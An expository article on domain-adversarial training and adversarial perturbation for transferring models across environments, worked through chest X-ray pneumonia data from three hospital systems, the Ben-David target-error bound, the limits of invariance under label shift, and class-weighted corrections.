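# Domain-adversarial training and adversarial perturbation of training environments

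## Changing environments and the two uses of an adversary

Domain-adversarial training and adversarial perturbation of training data are machine-learning methods for training a model in one environment to work in another. Ordinary training does not ensure that it will. A network trained on chest X-rays from one hospital will use anything in the images that helps predict the diagnosis, including traces of that hospital's equipment, but another hospital will have different equipment and patients. Both methods add an adversary to training. In domain-adversarial training, the adversary is a second network trained to tell which hospital an image came from. In adversarial perturbation, it is a procedure that alters or reweights the training images, within a set limit, to make them as hard as possible for the model.

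### One diagnosis, three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the problem on 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They trained networks to detect pneumonia and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is chance). A model trained at NIH scored 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai patients. A model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. Neither model did measurably worse on the Indiana radiographs than on new patients from the hospital where it was trained. However, the Indiana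 data included only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to reveal a modest drop.

Each hospital system here is a *domain* (or environment): a source of data with its own joint probability distribution over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. The domains whose labelled data train the model are the *source*, and the domain where the model will go to work is the *target*. Inside the network, an *encoder* $f$ turns each film into a vector of features $z = f(x)$, the *representation*, and a label predictor $h$ turns that vector into a diagnosis. *Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization, pools all the labelled films and picks the $f$ and $h$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ (a penalty for wrong predictions), with no attention to where a film came from:

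$$\min_{f,h}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(f(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Testing on pooled data can greatly overstate how well a model performs at each hospital. When Zech and colleagues trained a model on NIH and Mount Sinai films together, it reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same pool, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on NIH and Mount Sinai films respectively, and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The pooled figure is high in large part because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, using no information except the hospital, gives an AUC of 0.861.

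A network can do that ranking because the hospital can be identified from the film. A separate network correctly identified 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. Part of the signal was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right, but the token was not necessary. In a sample of NIH films, about 36 of the 49 regions in the average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The network could also distinguish films taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without an error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with inverted colours.

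*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that detecting scanner, hospital or demographic information does not prove that the diagnosis depends on it. The evidence is better for the pneumonia model. Zech and colleagues drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They fixed overall prevalence at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With 5% prevalence at both, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test films and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled films and 0.641 at Indiana. Only how well the hospital predicts the disease had changed, so the gain on the pooled films must come from recognizing the hospital. The Indiana estimates have wide confidence intervals, so it is uncertain how much accuracy the model loses there.

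*A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and found that models transferred between institutions when the X-ray devices had the same type of response function, but not when the types differed. In that case, device type is a more useful domain than hospital. "Site" in brain imaging is a broader domain, and *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) uses the word to cover the scanner, the scan settings and the people each centre recruited. The choice of domains determines which of these differences a method will treat as a nuisance.

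### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of films $x$ and diagnoses $y$ factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. Mount Sinai's patients average 63 years of age and NIH's 47, so the films show older chests, but a given film would mean the same risk of pneumonia in either place.
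- Label shift is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed. Mount Sinai has far more pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on its films.
- Conditional shift is a change in what the films of a given class look like, or in which label a given film should get. Another manufacturer's machine renders the same pneumonia differently.

Differences in labelling also cause conditional shift in the pneumonia data. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted a film as positive even when the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility. The other two hospital systems used stricter rules, so the same film could be labelled positive at Mount Sinai and negative at NIH.

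Telling covariate shift from label shift matters because the same unlabelled data can lead to opposite conclusions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Under covariate shift, the probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray has not changed, so a model that was accurate in August needs no correction. Under label shift, there is an outbreak, and an ambiguous X-ray is more likely to show pneumonia than it was in August. The model's predictions are still based on the August rate, so the true prevalence may well be above 5%.

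Which assumption is more natural depends partly on the direction of causation between image and label. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a biopsy result stands for a disease that shaped the image, so the label comes first and $p(x \mid y)$ is the stable distribution. A tumour outline drawn on the scan comes after the image, so $p(y \mid x)$ is the stable distribution. Labels taken from radiology reports, as in the pneumonia data, don't fit either case neatly, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

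Real moves between hospitals usually combine several kinds of shift. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. The patients also differed in age. The study found all five of the shifts that Castro and colleagues distinguish relevant to its data: population, prevalence, annotation, the appearance of the disease and image acquisition.

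The standard correction for covariate shift is to give more weight to source films that resemble target films, which requires the two sets to overlap. If a network can identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of films, the raw images hardly overlap. They may still overlap after encoding, which is the reason for working on the representation. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of handwritten digits from two collections, where the images differ but their extracted contours could look roughly alike.

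### Two situations, two adversaries

How a practitioner can respond depends on the data available. Suppose Mount Sinai wants to use a model trained at NIH and can supply its own films without diagnoses. This is *unsupervised domain adaptation*, which uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data. A manufacturer that sells the model to hospitals it has never dealt with has no target films, so its problem is *domain generalization*. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats this as the better approximation to real prediction problems, because real targets differ in unforeseen ways. That seems right for a product, but less so for a hospital with a large archive of its own.

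With target films available, the adversary can be a reader of the representation. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach a domain classifier $c$ to the encoder, next to the label predictor. It receives $z$ and guesses whether the film came from the source or the target. Training looks for

$$\min_{f,h}\ \max_{c}\ \Big[\, L_{\text{label}}(f,h)\ -\ \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(f,c)\,\Big]$$

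where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the average loss of the diagnosis on labelled source films and $L_{\text{domain}}$ the loss of the domain classifier on films from both hospitals. The classifier $c$ appears only in the subtracted term, so maximizing over $c$ makes its guesses as good as possible. The encoder $f$ pulls the same term the other way, towards features from which even a good classifier guesses badly, while it keeps the diagnosis accurate. (In practice one layer that reverses the sign of a gradient does both jobs in a single pass.) The invariance weight $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the hospital counts against getting the diagnosis right, and at $\lambda = 0$ the encoder and label predictor are back to ordinary training.

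This adversary protects against differences between the domains it has seen. If the metal token and the look of a particular machine distinguish NIH films from Mount Sinai films, training pushes the encoder to drop both, and nobody has to know beforehand that the token exists. The method needs films from at least two domains, labeled by domain, but it doesn't need diagnoses for the target domain. It offers no direct guarantee for a third hospital with a third kind of machine. It also assumes that some single predictor works well in both domains, an assumption that appears as a term in the error bound from which Ganin and colleagues derive the method.

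Without target films, the adversary can work on the training data instead. The model minimizes its loss on the worst distribution $Q$ in a stated set $\mathcal{U}$ around the training data, an approach that goes by the name of distributionally robust optimization:

$$\min_{f,h}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\Big[\ell\big(h(f(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ might contain every version of the training films whose contrast differs from the original by no more than a fixed amount. The adversary then picks the most harmful change for each film, and the model trains on the altered films. Alternatively, $\mathcal{U}$ might contain every mixture of the source hospitals. The adversary then leaves the images unchanged and can only shift weight to the hospital where the model does worst. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the training distribution, the method reduces to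 ordinary training.

This protection extends to any hospital whose films fall inside $\mathcal{U}$, including hospitals that nobody has visited, but someone has to choose $\mathcal{U}$. If it contains only contrast changes, the metal token stays in its corner and the model can still use it. If it is very broad, it includes films that are still labeled "pneumonia" even though the pneumonia is no longer visible. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues, describes one way to address this second problem. The method, CrossGrad, perturbs each input in the direction that most changes its apparent domain while disturbing its class as little as possible. CrossGrad again requires domain labels, which plain perturbation does not.

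| Data at hand | Situation | Adversary that applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled source films, unlabelled target films | Unsupervised domain adaptation | Domain classifier, source against target. Perturbation also works but ignores the target films. |
| Labelled films from several known sources, nothing from the target | Domain generalization | Domain classifier among the sources, reweighting towards the worst source, or perturbation |
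| Labelled films from one source, or from several with no record of which is which | Domain generalization | Perturbation, or reweighting of individual films. A domain classifier has no domain labels to learn from. |

### Invariance, overall and within each class

When the domain classifier can do no better than chance, however powerful it is, the representation has the same distribution in both domains:

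$$p_S(z) = p_T(z)$$

with $S$ for source and $T$ for target. This is *invariance*. *Class-conditional invariance* asks for the same thing separately among the sick and among the healthy:

$$p_S(z \mid y) = p_T(z \mid y) \quad \text{for every label } y$$

When one hospital has a higher proportion of sick patients, an encoder can satisfy class-conditional invariance without satisfying marginal invariance. Suppose an encoder reduces each film to one number, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none, and is never wrong. Each class gets the same number at both hospitals, so class-conditional invariance holds exactly. But 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films get a 1, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A domain classifier that predicts "Mount Sinai" for every 1 and "NIH" for every 0 is right on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 98.8% of the NIH films, or 66.5% of an equal mixture. The adversary would penalize the encoder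 because its correct diagnoses help predict the hospital.

To be invariant, the encoder would have to output 1 at the same rate at both hospitals. If it stays correct at Mount Sinai, it must mark 34.2% of NIH patients as sick when only 1.2% are, giving at least 330 false alarms per 1,000 patients. If it uses a rate between these two, the error rates at the two hospitals still add up to at least 33 percentage points. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general trade-off of this kind for any method that seeks an invariant representation when label rates differ.

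The conflict disappears when prevalence is equal, because $p(z)$ is the average of $p(z \mid y)$ weighted by how common each label is. Class-conditional invariance then implies invariance, but not the reverse. Suppose half the patients at each hospital are sick, and the encoder outputs 1 for sick patients at NIH and healthy patients at Mount Sinai, and 0 for everyone else. Both hospitals have 50% ones, so the domain classifier can't do better than chance, yet a predictor trained at NIH gets every Mount Sinai patient wrong. An encoder that maps every film to the same number satisfies both definitions but is useless, so the label loss has to stay in the objective.

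Class-conditional invariance is therefore usually the better goal, but checking it directly requires diagnoses from the target hospital, which unsupervised adaptation lacks. It also does not arise automatically. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports a test of existing pretrained encoders on images of white blood cells. Even within a single cell type, where differences in prevalence cannot help, a linear classifier identified the scanner almost perfectly, with a mean score of 0.990. Much of the scanner signal appeared to be a constant offset for each scanner, which rescaling the features removes. The problem was harder to correct in brain scans. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, compared eight representations across 17 public datasets and tested whether a classifier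 for MRI sequence type would transfer to an unseen dataset. In most representations, the features that separate one sequence from another pointed in different directions in different datasets. Subtracting each dataset's average could not fix that, and adversarial removal of the dataset signal did not improve transfer either.

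## Deciding whether to hide the domain

In the brain-scan comparison, an adversary removed the dataset signal, but transfer did not improve. The usual argument for hiding the domain comes from an upper bound on target error that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2006 and refined in 2010. Most objections to the method concern one quantity in that bound, which can grow when an encoder hides the domain and which nobody can measure without target labels.

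### The bound, term by term

Suppose the diagnosis is yes or no, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture. Write $\varepsilon_S(g)$ and $\varepsilon_T(g)$ for the proportions of source and target films that a classifier $g$ gets wrong. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, give the 2010 version of the bound, which holds for every $g$ in $\mathcal{H}$:

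$$\varepsilon_T(g)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(g)\ +\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)\ +\ \beta, \qquad \beta=\min_{g^*\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(g^*)+\varepsilon_T(g^*)\big]$$

- The source error $\varepsilon_S(g)$ is easy to estimate from labelled source films kept out of training.
- The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how well classifiers can tell the two domains apart. Estimating it takes films from both hospitals but no diagnoses.
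- The joint error $\beta$ is the sum of the two error rates of the single classifier that does best on both domains together. Estimating it takes target diagnoses. (Many papers call it $\lambda$, which here stands for the invariance weight.)

The divergence builds on a simpler quantity, the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(S,T)=2\,\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim S}[\eta(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim T}[\eta(x)=1]\Big|$$

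The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is twice the largest difference between the rates at which any one classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ flags films from the two hospitals. It is 0 if every classifier flags both hospitals' films at the same rate and 2 if some classifier flags every film from one hospital and none from the other. The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence uses pairs of classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ instead, and a pair flags a film when the two classifiers disagree about it.

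Disagreements matter because of how the proof works. Let $g^*$ be the classifier that achieves the joint error. The rate at which $g$ and $g^*$ disagree can change by at most half the divergence between source and target, so

$$\varepsilon_T(g)\le \varepsilon_T(g^*)+\Pr_T[g\ne g^*]\le \varepsilon_T(g^*)+\Pr_S[g\ne g^*]+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}\le \varepsilon_T(g^*)+\varepsilon_S(g^*)+\varepsilon_S(g)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$$

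The last step holds because two classifiers can disagree on a source film only if at least one of them is wrong about it.

Nobody can search a whole class of networks for the largest gap, but training a domain classifier gives an approximation. If it flags source films, its error $e$ on an equal mixture of the domains is half of one minus the gap. The gap is therefore $1-2e$, and doubling it gives the *proxy distance*:

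$$\hat d = 2(1-2e)$$

A domain classifier with 5% error gives a proxy distance of 1.8. At 40% error the distance is 0.4, and at 50%, which is chance level, it is 0. Ganin and colleagues compute this distance by training a linear classifier or a small network on one part of the data and measuring its error $e$ on the rest. A weak classifier makes more errors than a better one would, so the proxy can understate the distance between two domains.

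On the raw pneumonia films, a network confused NIH with Mount Sinai less than 0.1% of the time. This puts the proxy distance above 1.99. The bound adds half of that distance, which is enough to allow a target error of nearly 100%. If an encoder could raise the domain classifier's error to 40%, the distance would add only 20 percentage points. These figures leave out the terms for finite samples, which grow with the flexibility of $\mathcal{H}$. Sicilia and colleagues note that these terms dominate for neural networks. The bound is more useful for deciding what to minimize than for predicting the error rate.

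### Why the bound suggests hiding the domain, and why it guarantees nothing

The same inequality holds if the classifier works on features $z=f(x)$ instead of films. We can then choose the encoder $f$, and the bound seems to favor one that keeps the source error low while making the domains hard to tell apart. Domain-adversarial training looks for such an encoder. It leaves out the joint error on the assumption that it is small, which seems harmless when one network could plausibly do well at both hospitals.

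However, the joint error does not stay the same when the encoder changes. For a fixed encoder only the label predictor $h$ can vary, and the relevant quantity becomes

$$\beta_f=\min_{h}\big[\varepsilon_S(h\circ f)+\varepsilon_T(h\circ f)\big]$$

In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) prove that fixing an encoder never raises the divergence and never lowers the joint error. The joint error can't fall because the predictors that work through one encoder are a subset of all the original classifiers, so the best of them can't beat the best of the full set. An encoder can therefore make both measurable terms small while the joint error rises undetected.

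*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives a one-dimensional example in which the joint error goes from its lowest possible value to 1:

- Source inputs are uniform on $(-1,0)$, with label 1 above $-\tfrac12$ and label 0 below.
- Target inputs are uniform on $(1,2)$, with label 1 below $\tfrac32$ and label 0 above.

A classifier that answers 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ and 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\beta=0$. Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform on $(0,1)$, and no domain classifier can beat chance. But the source inputs with label 1 now lie above $\tfrac12$, while the target inputs with label 1 lie below it. The source input $-0.25$, with label 1, and the target input $1.75$, with label 0, both land on $0.75$. Whatever a predictor answers there, it is wrong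 in exactly one domain. The same holds at every other point, so

$$\varepsilon_S(h\circ f)+\varepsilon_T(h\circ f)=1 \quad\text{for every predictor } h$$

A predictor that is perfect on the source gets every target input wrong. The bound still holds, but it allows a target error of up to 1, so it gives no information.

An encoder that adds 1 to source inputs as before but replaces a target input $x$ with $2-x$ would have worked. Both domains are again uniform on $(0,1)$, and label 1 lies above $\tfrac12$ in both. This encoder and the earlier one both have zero source error and zero divergence, so domain-adversarial training does not favour the good one, and more unlabelled data would not change this.

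This example may look contrived because its inputs come from two separate intervals. Johansson and colleagues give a version with two features that is easy to adapt to hospitals. Each film shows a lung shadow if and only if the patient is sick, and also carries the mark of one of two machines. Half the patients at each hospital are sick. The source hospital sends sick patients to machine A and healthy ones to machine B, and the target hospital does the opposite. An encoder that keeps only the machine's mark is perfectly invariant, because each machine takes half the films at both hospitals. But a classifier trained on that mark at the source hospital diagnoses every source patient correctly and every target patient incorrectly. An encoder that keeps only the shadow is equally invariant, and a classifier trained on its output is correct for every patient at both hospitals.

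This example satisfies the strong assumptions that film and diagnosis are related in the same way at both hospitals and that an invariant representation supporting perfect diagnosis exists. Johansson and colleagues conclude that the existence of such a representation is necessary but not sufficient for the method to work reliably. If two predictors are both consistent with the labelled source data, the unlabelled target data and the practitioner's assumptions, but give different predictions on the target, no algorithm can determine which is right. Choosing between them requires target labels or knowledge of the problem, such as the fact that the hospitals assign machines differently.

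### What unequal prevalence costs

Unequal label rates create a problem even if the encoder never swaps the classes. Suppose 50% of source patients and 80% of target patients are positive, and the representation is perfectly invariant. A predictor that sees only the representation must give positive answers at the same rate $r$ in both domains. The number of positive answers differs from the number of positive patients by the false positives minus the false negatives, so the error rate in a domain is at least the difference between $r$ and that domain's prevalence:

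$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ |r-0.5|+|r-0.8|\ \ge\ 0.3$$

The two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, whatever $r$ is. A predictor that makes no errors on the source has $r=0.5$, so it misses at least 30 of every 80 positive patients in the target. The 33-point minimum for the pneumonia films follows in the same way.

Counting also shows how much of the domain signal has to survive. If the best possible domain classifier has error $e$, the rates of positive answers can differ between domains by up to $1-2e$, and the minimum becomes

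$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ |p_S-p_T|-(1-2e)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the two prevalences. With 50% and 80% positives, a domain classifier with 40% error leaves a minimum of 10 points, and one with 35% error leaves none. A perfect diagnosis at both hospitals therefore requires features from which a domain classifier can be right at least 65% of the time. Pushing its accuracy down to 50% forces errors in the diagnosis.

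*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* reaches a similar conclusion through information theory. It measures the difference between two distributions by the Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$, the entropy of their equal mixture minus the average of their entropies. This is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 bit. With $d_{JS}=\sqrt{D_{JS}}$, the theorem is

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(p_S(y),p_T(y))-d_{JS}(p_S(z),p_T(z))\Big)^2$$

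provided that the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. The proof rests on two facts. Predictions computed from $z$ cannot differ more between domains than $z$ itself does, and in each domain the distance between the true and predicted label distributions is at most the square root of the error rate.

If one domain has 50% positives and the other 80%, an equal mixture has 65% positives and an entropy of 0.934 bits. The two domains have entropies of 1 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.861. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mixture's entropy minus this average, about 0.073 bits (0.051 nats). With perfect invariance, the distance between the feature distributions is zero, so the theorem's lower bound on the combined error is half of 0.073, or 3.7 percentage points. Counting gives 30 points, about eight times as much. A small bound from the theorem is therefore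 not evidence that label shift causes little error.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of classes and to adversaries that also see the label predictor's output. In both versions, the minimum is zero when the domains have equal label rates. Alignment is still not safe in that case, because the one-dimensional example has 50% positives in both domains and its errors sum to 1.

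### Lost information and domains that barely overlap

A non-invertible encoder maps some different films to the same features, losing the differences between them. Training it to hide the domain encourages this, because the differences that identify a hospital are often the ones it must remove. Removing them does harm if they also matter for the diagnosis. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's, so training to hide the hospital encourages the encoder to discard signs of age. If age affects how likely an ambiguous shadow is to be pneumonia, losing those signs makes the diagnosis worse.

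Johansson and colleagues derive a bound in which the extra target error from such losses is a separate term. This term is zero if the encoder is invertible or if the lost information matters equally for the diagnosis in both domains. Like the joint error, it depends on target labels. They conjecture that it is larger for encoders that are further from invertible, and suggest training the encoder so that the input can be reconstructed from the features. However, a fully invertible encoder cannot increase the overlap between the domains.

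Their other objection is that invariance is a stronger condition than transfer requires. If every kind of film at the target hospital also occurs at the source hospital, and a given film means the same thing at both, a model will learn what it needs from enough source data, even if the proportions differ. Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, multiplies the loss on each source film by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. It also requires the source to cover the target, and its estimates are unstable where source films are sparse.

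A measure of distance between distributions can fail to show whether the source covers the target. Johansson and colleagues construct two pairs of domains. The source covers the target completely in the first pair but leaves part of it uncovered in the second. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance, is smaller for the second pair, although only the first has enough information for reliable transfer. Their own measure, which counts only excess target probability where the source is sparse, is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

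They also tested the point on handwritten digits. The source was the standard MNIST collection, and the target was the same collection with more and more digit classes removed. The source always covered the target, so ordinary training should have been enough. Domain-adversarial training did worse as more classes were removed from the target. When the target was MNIST-M, which places the digits over colour photographs, the domains did not overlap at all. Domain-adversarial training then helped while the label rates were similar, but with enough classes removed it did no better than ordinary training on the source.

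The researchers then froze each adversarially trained encoder and fitted a new label predictor using target labels. The new predictor did almost as well as a network trained fully on the target, so lost information explains little of the failure in these tests. The encoder still separated the target's digits, but a predictor trained on the source put the boundaries in the wrong places. The same would happen in the one-dimensional example, where a predictor fitted to target labels would be perfect.

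MNIST-M also provides some of the better evidence for the method. Johansson and colleagues note that earlier work had reached over 55% accuracy on MNIST-M by training on MNIST alone, over 80% by adding unlabelled target images, and over 95% with target labels. Weighting the MNIST images could not have produced the gain from unlabelled images, because none of those plain digits resemble MNIST-M's full-colour images. Hiding the domain can help most when the inputs hardly overlap but the classes would look alike once an encoder removed a nuisance such as the background.

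### Correcting for label rates

Tachet des Combes and colleagues answer the label-shift objection by changing what the adversary compares. They assume *generalized label shift*, which means that there is a representation whose distribution within each class is the same across domains, even if label rates differ. Ordinary label shift assumes this of the images themselves.

Their method gives each source example a weight according to its class:

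$$w_y=\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

If 50% of source examples and 80% of target examples are positive, each positive source example gets a weight of 1.6 and each negative one gets 0.4. The weighted source then also has 80% positives, so an encoder that separates the classes perfectly can produce the same feature distribution in both domains, and the adversary no longer penalizes that separation.

The target prevalence is unknown, but the method can estimate it from the classifier's mistakes on the source. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones, and it flags 76% of target films. If both rates also hold at the target hospital, the prevalence $p$ there satisfies

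$$0.9\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.76$$

and $p=0.8$. With many classes the same idea becomes $\mathbf{w}=\mathbf{C}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu}$, where $\mathbf{C}$ records how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs in the source, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ records how often each class is predicted in the target. Inverting $\mathbf{C}$ is unstable with limited data, so the researchers look for non-negative weights that fit the equation as closely as possible. They update the weights after every pass through the data.

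This is somewhat circular, because the estimate is correct if class-conditional invariance already holds, but the weights are supposed to help produce that invariance. Suppose training starts with equal weights and reaches a perfectly invariant representation with no source errors. The classifier will call 50% of target patients positive because the features have the same distribution in both domains. The estimated prevalences will then be equal, so the weights will not change. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee convergence to the true weights. In their experiments, the estimates improved during training but did not become exact.

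To test the method under strong label shift, they kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes in several standard collections. These are the average target accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial | With estimated weights | With true weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA (synthetic to real images) | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
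| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

On Office-Home, the unweighted adversary was hardly better than ordinary training, so nearly all of the gain came from the weights. On the original collections, where the label rates were closer, the weights added between 1.2 and 2.7 points. In a further test on the digits, the benefit came mainly from weighting the adversary's loss. Weighting only that loss, with the true weights, raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while rebalancing only the label loss raised it to 84.5%. All of these figures are the best accuracies reached at any point in training. Finding that point requires target labels, so each method would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

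Weighting does not prevent the classes from being swapped. When each class has the same prevalence in both domains, as in the one-dimensional example, every weight is 1 and weighting has no effect. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the weighted distributions is enough for class-conditional invariance if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains. This invariance guarantees that the source and target errors add up to at most twice the highest error rate of any class in the source, which is measurable. But checking whether each class keeps its region in the target again requires target labels.

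Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that no transformation of the inputs can correct label shift, in the sense that no encoder can make the joint distribution of features and labels equal in both domains when the label rates differ. An encoder changes only the features, so if 50% of examples are positive in one domain and 80% in the other, those rates do not change. They also prove that, even when the label rates differ, some predictor makes no errors in either domain if the representation is class-conditionally invariant and the classes do not overlap in it.

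Label rates matter to the predictor when the classes overlap. Suppose a certain feature value is twice as common among healthy patients as among sick ones at both hospitals. At the first hospital, where half the patients are sick, a patient with that value has a one-in-three chance of being sick, so the best answer is "healthy". At the second, where 80% are sick, the chance is two in three, so the best answer is "sick". A predictor trained at the first hospital therefore gives the wrong answer at the second, even though the features match within each class. Luo and Ren show that class-conditional invariance and the correct class weights together remove the discrepancy, so that any predictor's weighted source error equals its target error. Rebalancing the label loss may have added so little on digits because their classes hardly overlap. Chest films with and without pneumonia are much harder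 to tell apart.

Another option is to leave the representation alone. In *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift*, Imani, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adjust only the final classifier, so that its predictions on the target follow the directions in which the target's features vary most. Their method assumes that the labels vary mainly along those directions, but not that the joint error is small. In seven of the ten datasets they examined, fewer than ten directions captured nearly all of the label variation that the features could explain, but 231 of 769 were needed for an English text dataset. A practitioner can check this assumption on the source before relying on it for the target. They report that, on two-class digit tasks, their method tolerates imbalance in one domain where a domain-adversarial baseline does not.

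### When the target is unknown

A manufacturer with no target films can only align the source hospitals with one another, and the original bound does not mention divergences between sources. Sicilia and colleagues build on earlier work to derive a bound that does. For sources $S_1,\dots,S_k$ and any fixed weights $\varphi_i$ that add up to 1,

$$\varepsilon_T(g)\le \sum_i\varphi_i\,\varepsilon_{S_i}(g)+\tfrac12\max_{i,j}d(S_i,S_j)+\tfrac12\min_{Q\in\mathcal{O}}d(Q,T)+\sum_i\varphi_i\beta_i$$

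where $d$ is the same divergence as before and $\beta_i$ is the joint error for source $i$ and the target. The set $\mathcal{O}$ can contain every distribution that is no further from any source than the two most different sources are from each other. That includes all mixtures of the sources and some distributions that are not mixtures.

The theoretical case for aligning the sources is that it reduces the largest divergence between them. But it also shrinks $\mathcal{O}$, so the target may end up further from every distribution in $\mathcal{O}$. If the sources are perfectly aligned, the bound reduces to the two-domain bound, which still includes the divergence between the sources and the unseen target, and training does not minimize that divergence. The method therefore depends on the target differing from the sources in the same ways as they differ from one another. If the source hospitals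 use three makes of machine and the new hospital uses a fourth, an encoder that ignores the make may work there too. But aligning three hospitals for adults gives no particular reason to expect success at a hospital that treats only children.

To counteract the shrinking, Sicilia and colleagues alter half of the training images so that the domain classifier finds them easier to place, which keeps the sources more varied while the encoder tries to align them. They tested this by holding out each of four visual styles in turn:

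| Collection and network | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial | With altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.9 | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 |

The figures are percent accuracies averaged over three runs, with settings chosen without looking at the target. Aligning the sources improved accuracy by two points or more on PACS, which has seven categories, and by very little on Office-Home, which has 65. The altered images added less than a point each time, and such a small gain is weak evidence for the theory behind them.

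Sicilia and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the joint error stays small after encoding. They consider it unclear how much non-invertible encoders raise this error in practice, and they recommend the weighted method when label shift is known to be large. The theory supports hiding the domain when one predictor can still serve both domains after encoding, but it gives no way to confirm this condition from unlabelled data.

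### What to check before using the method

1. Check that there is a difference to hide. Train a domain classifier on the features of an ordinarily trained model. If its error is close to 50%, the adversary has little to remove, and poor target accuracy must have another cause.
2. Compare the kinds of input, apart from their proportions. If the source already contains every kind of film found in the target, try ordinary training and importance weighting first.
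3. Make sure that the labels mean the same thing. If the hospitals label by different rules, as Mount Sinai and NIH did, no encoder can fix that.
4. Estimate the target prevalence from hospital records if possible, or from the classifier's source error rates if not. Subtract one prevalence from the other to get the minimum combined error under full invariance. If the result is more than the application can tolerate, weight the adversary by class or don't aim for full invariance.
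5. List what distinguishes the domains and ask whether a doctor would use any of it. A metal token or an inverted colour scale is safe to hide. Age and severity of illness may not be.
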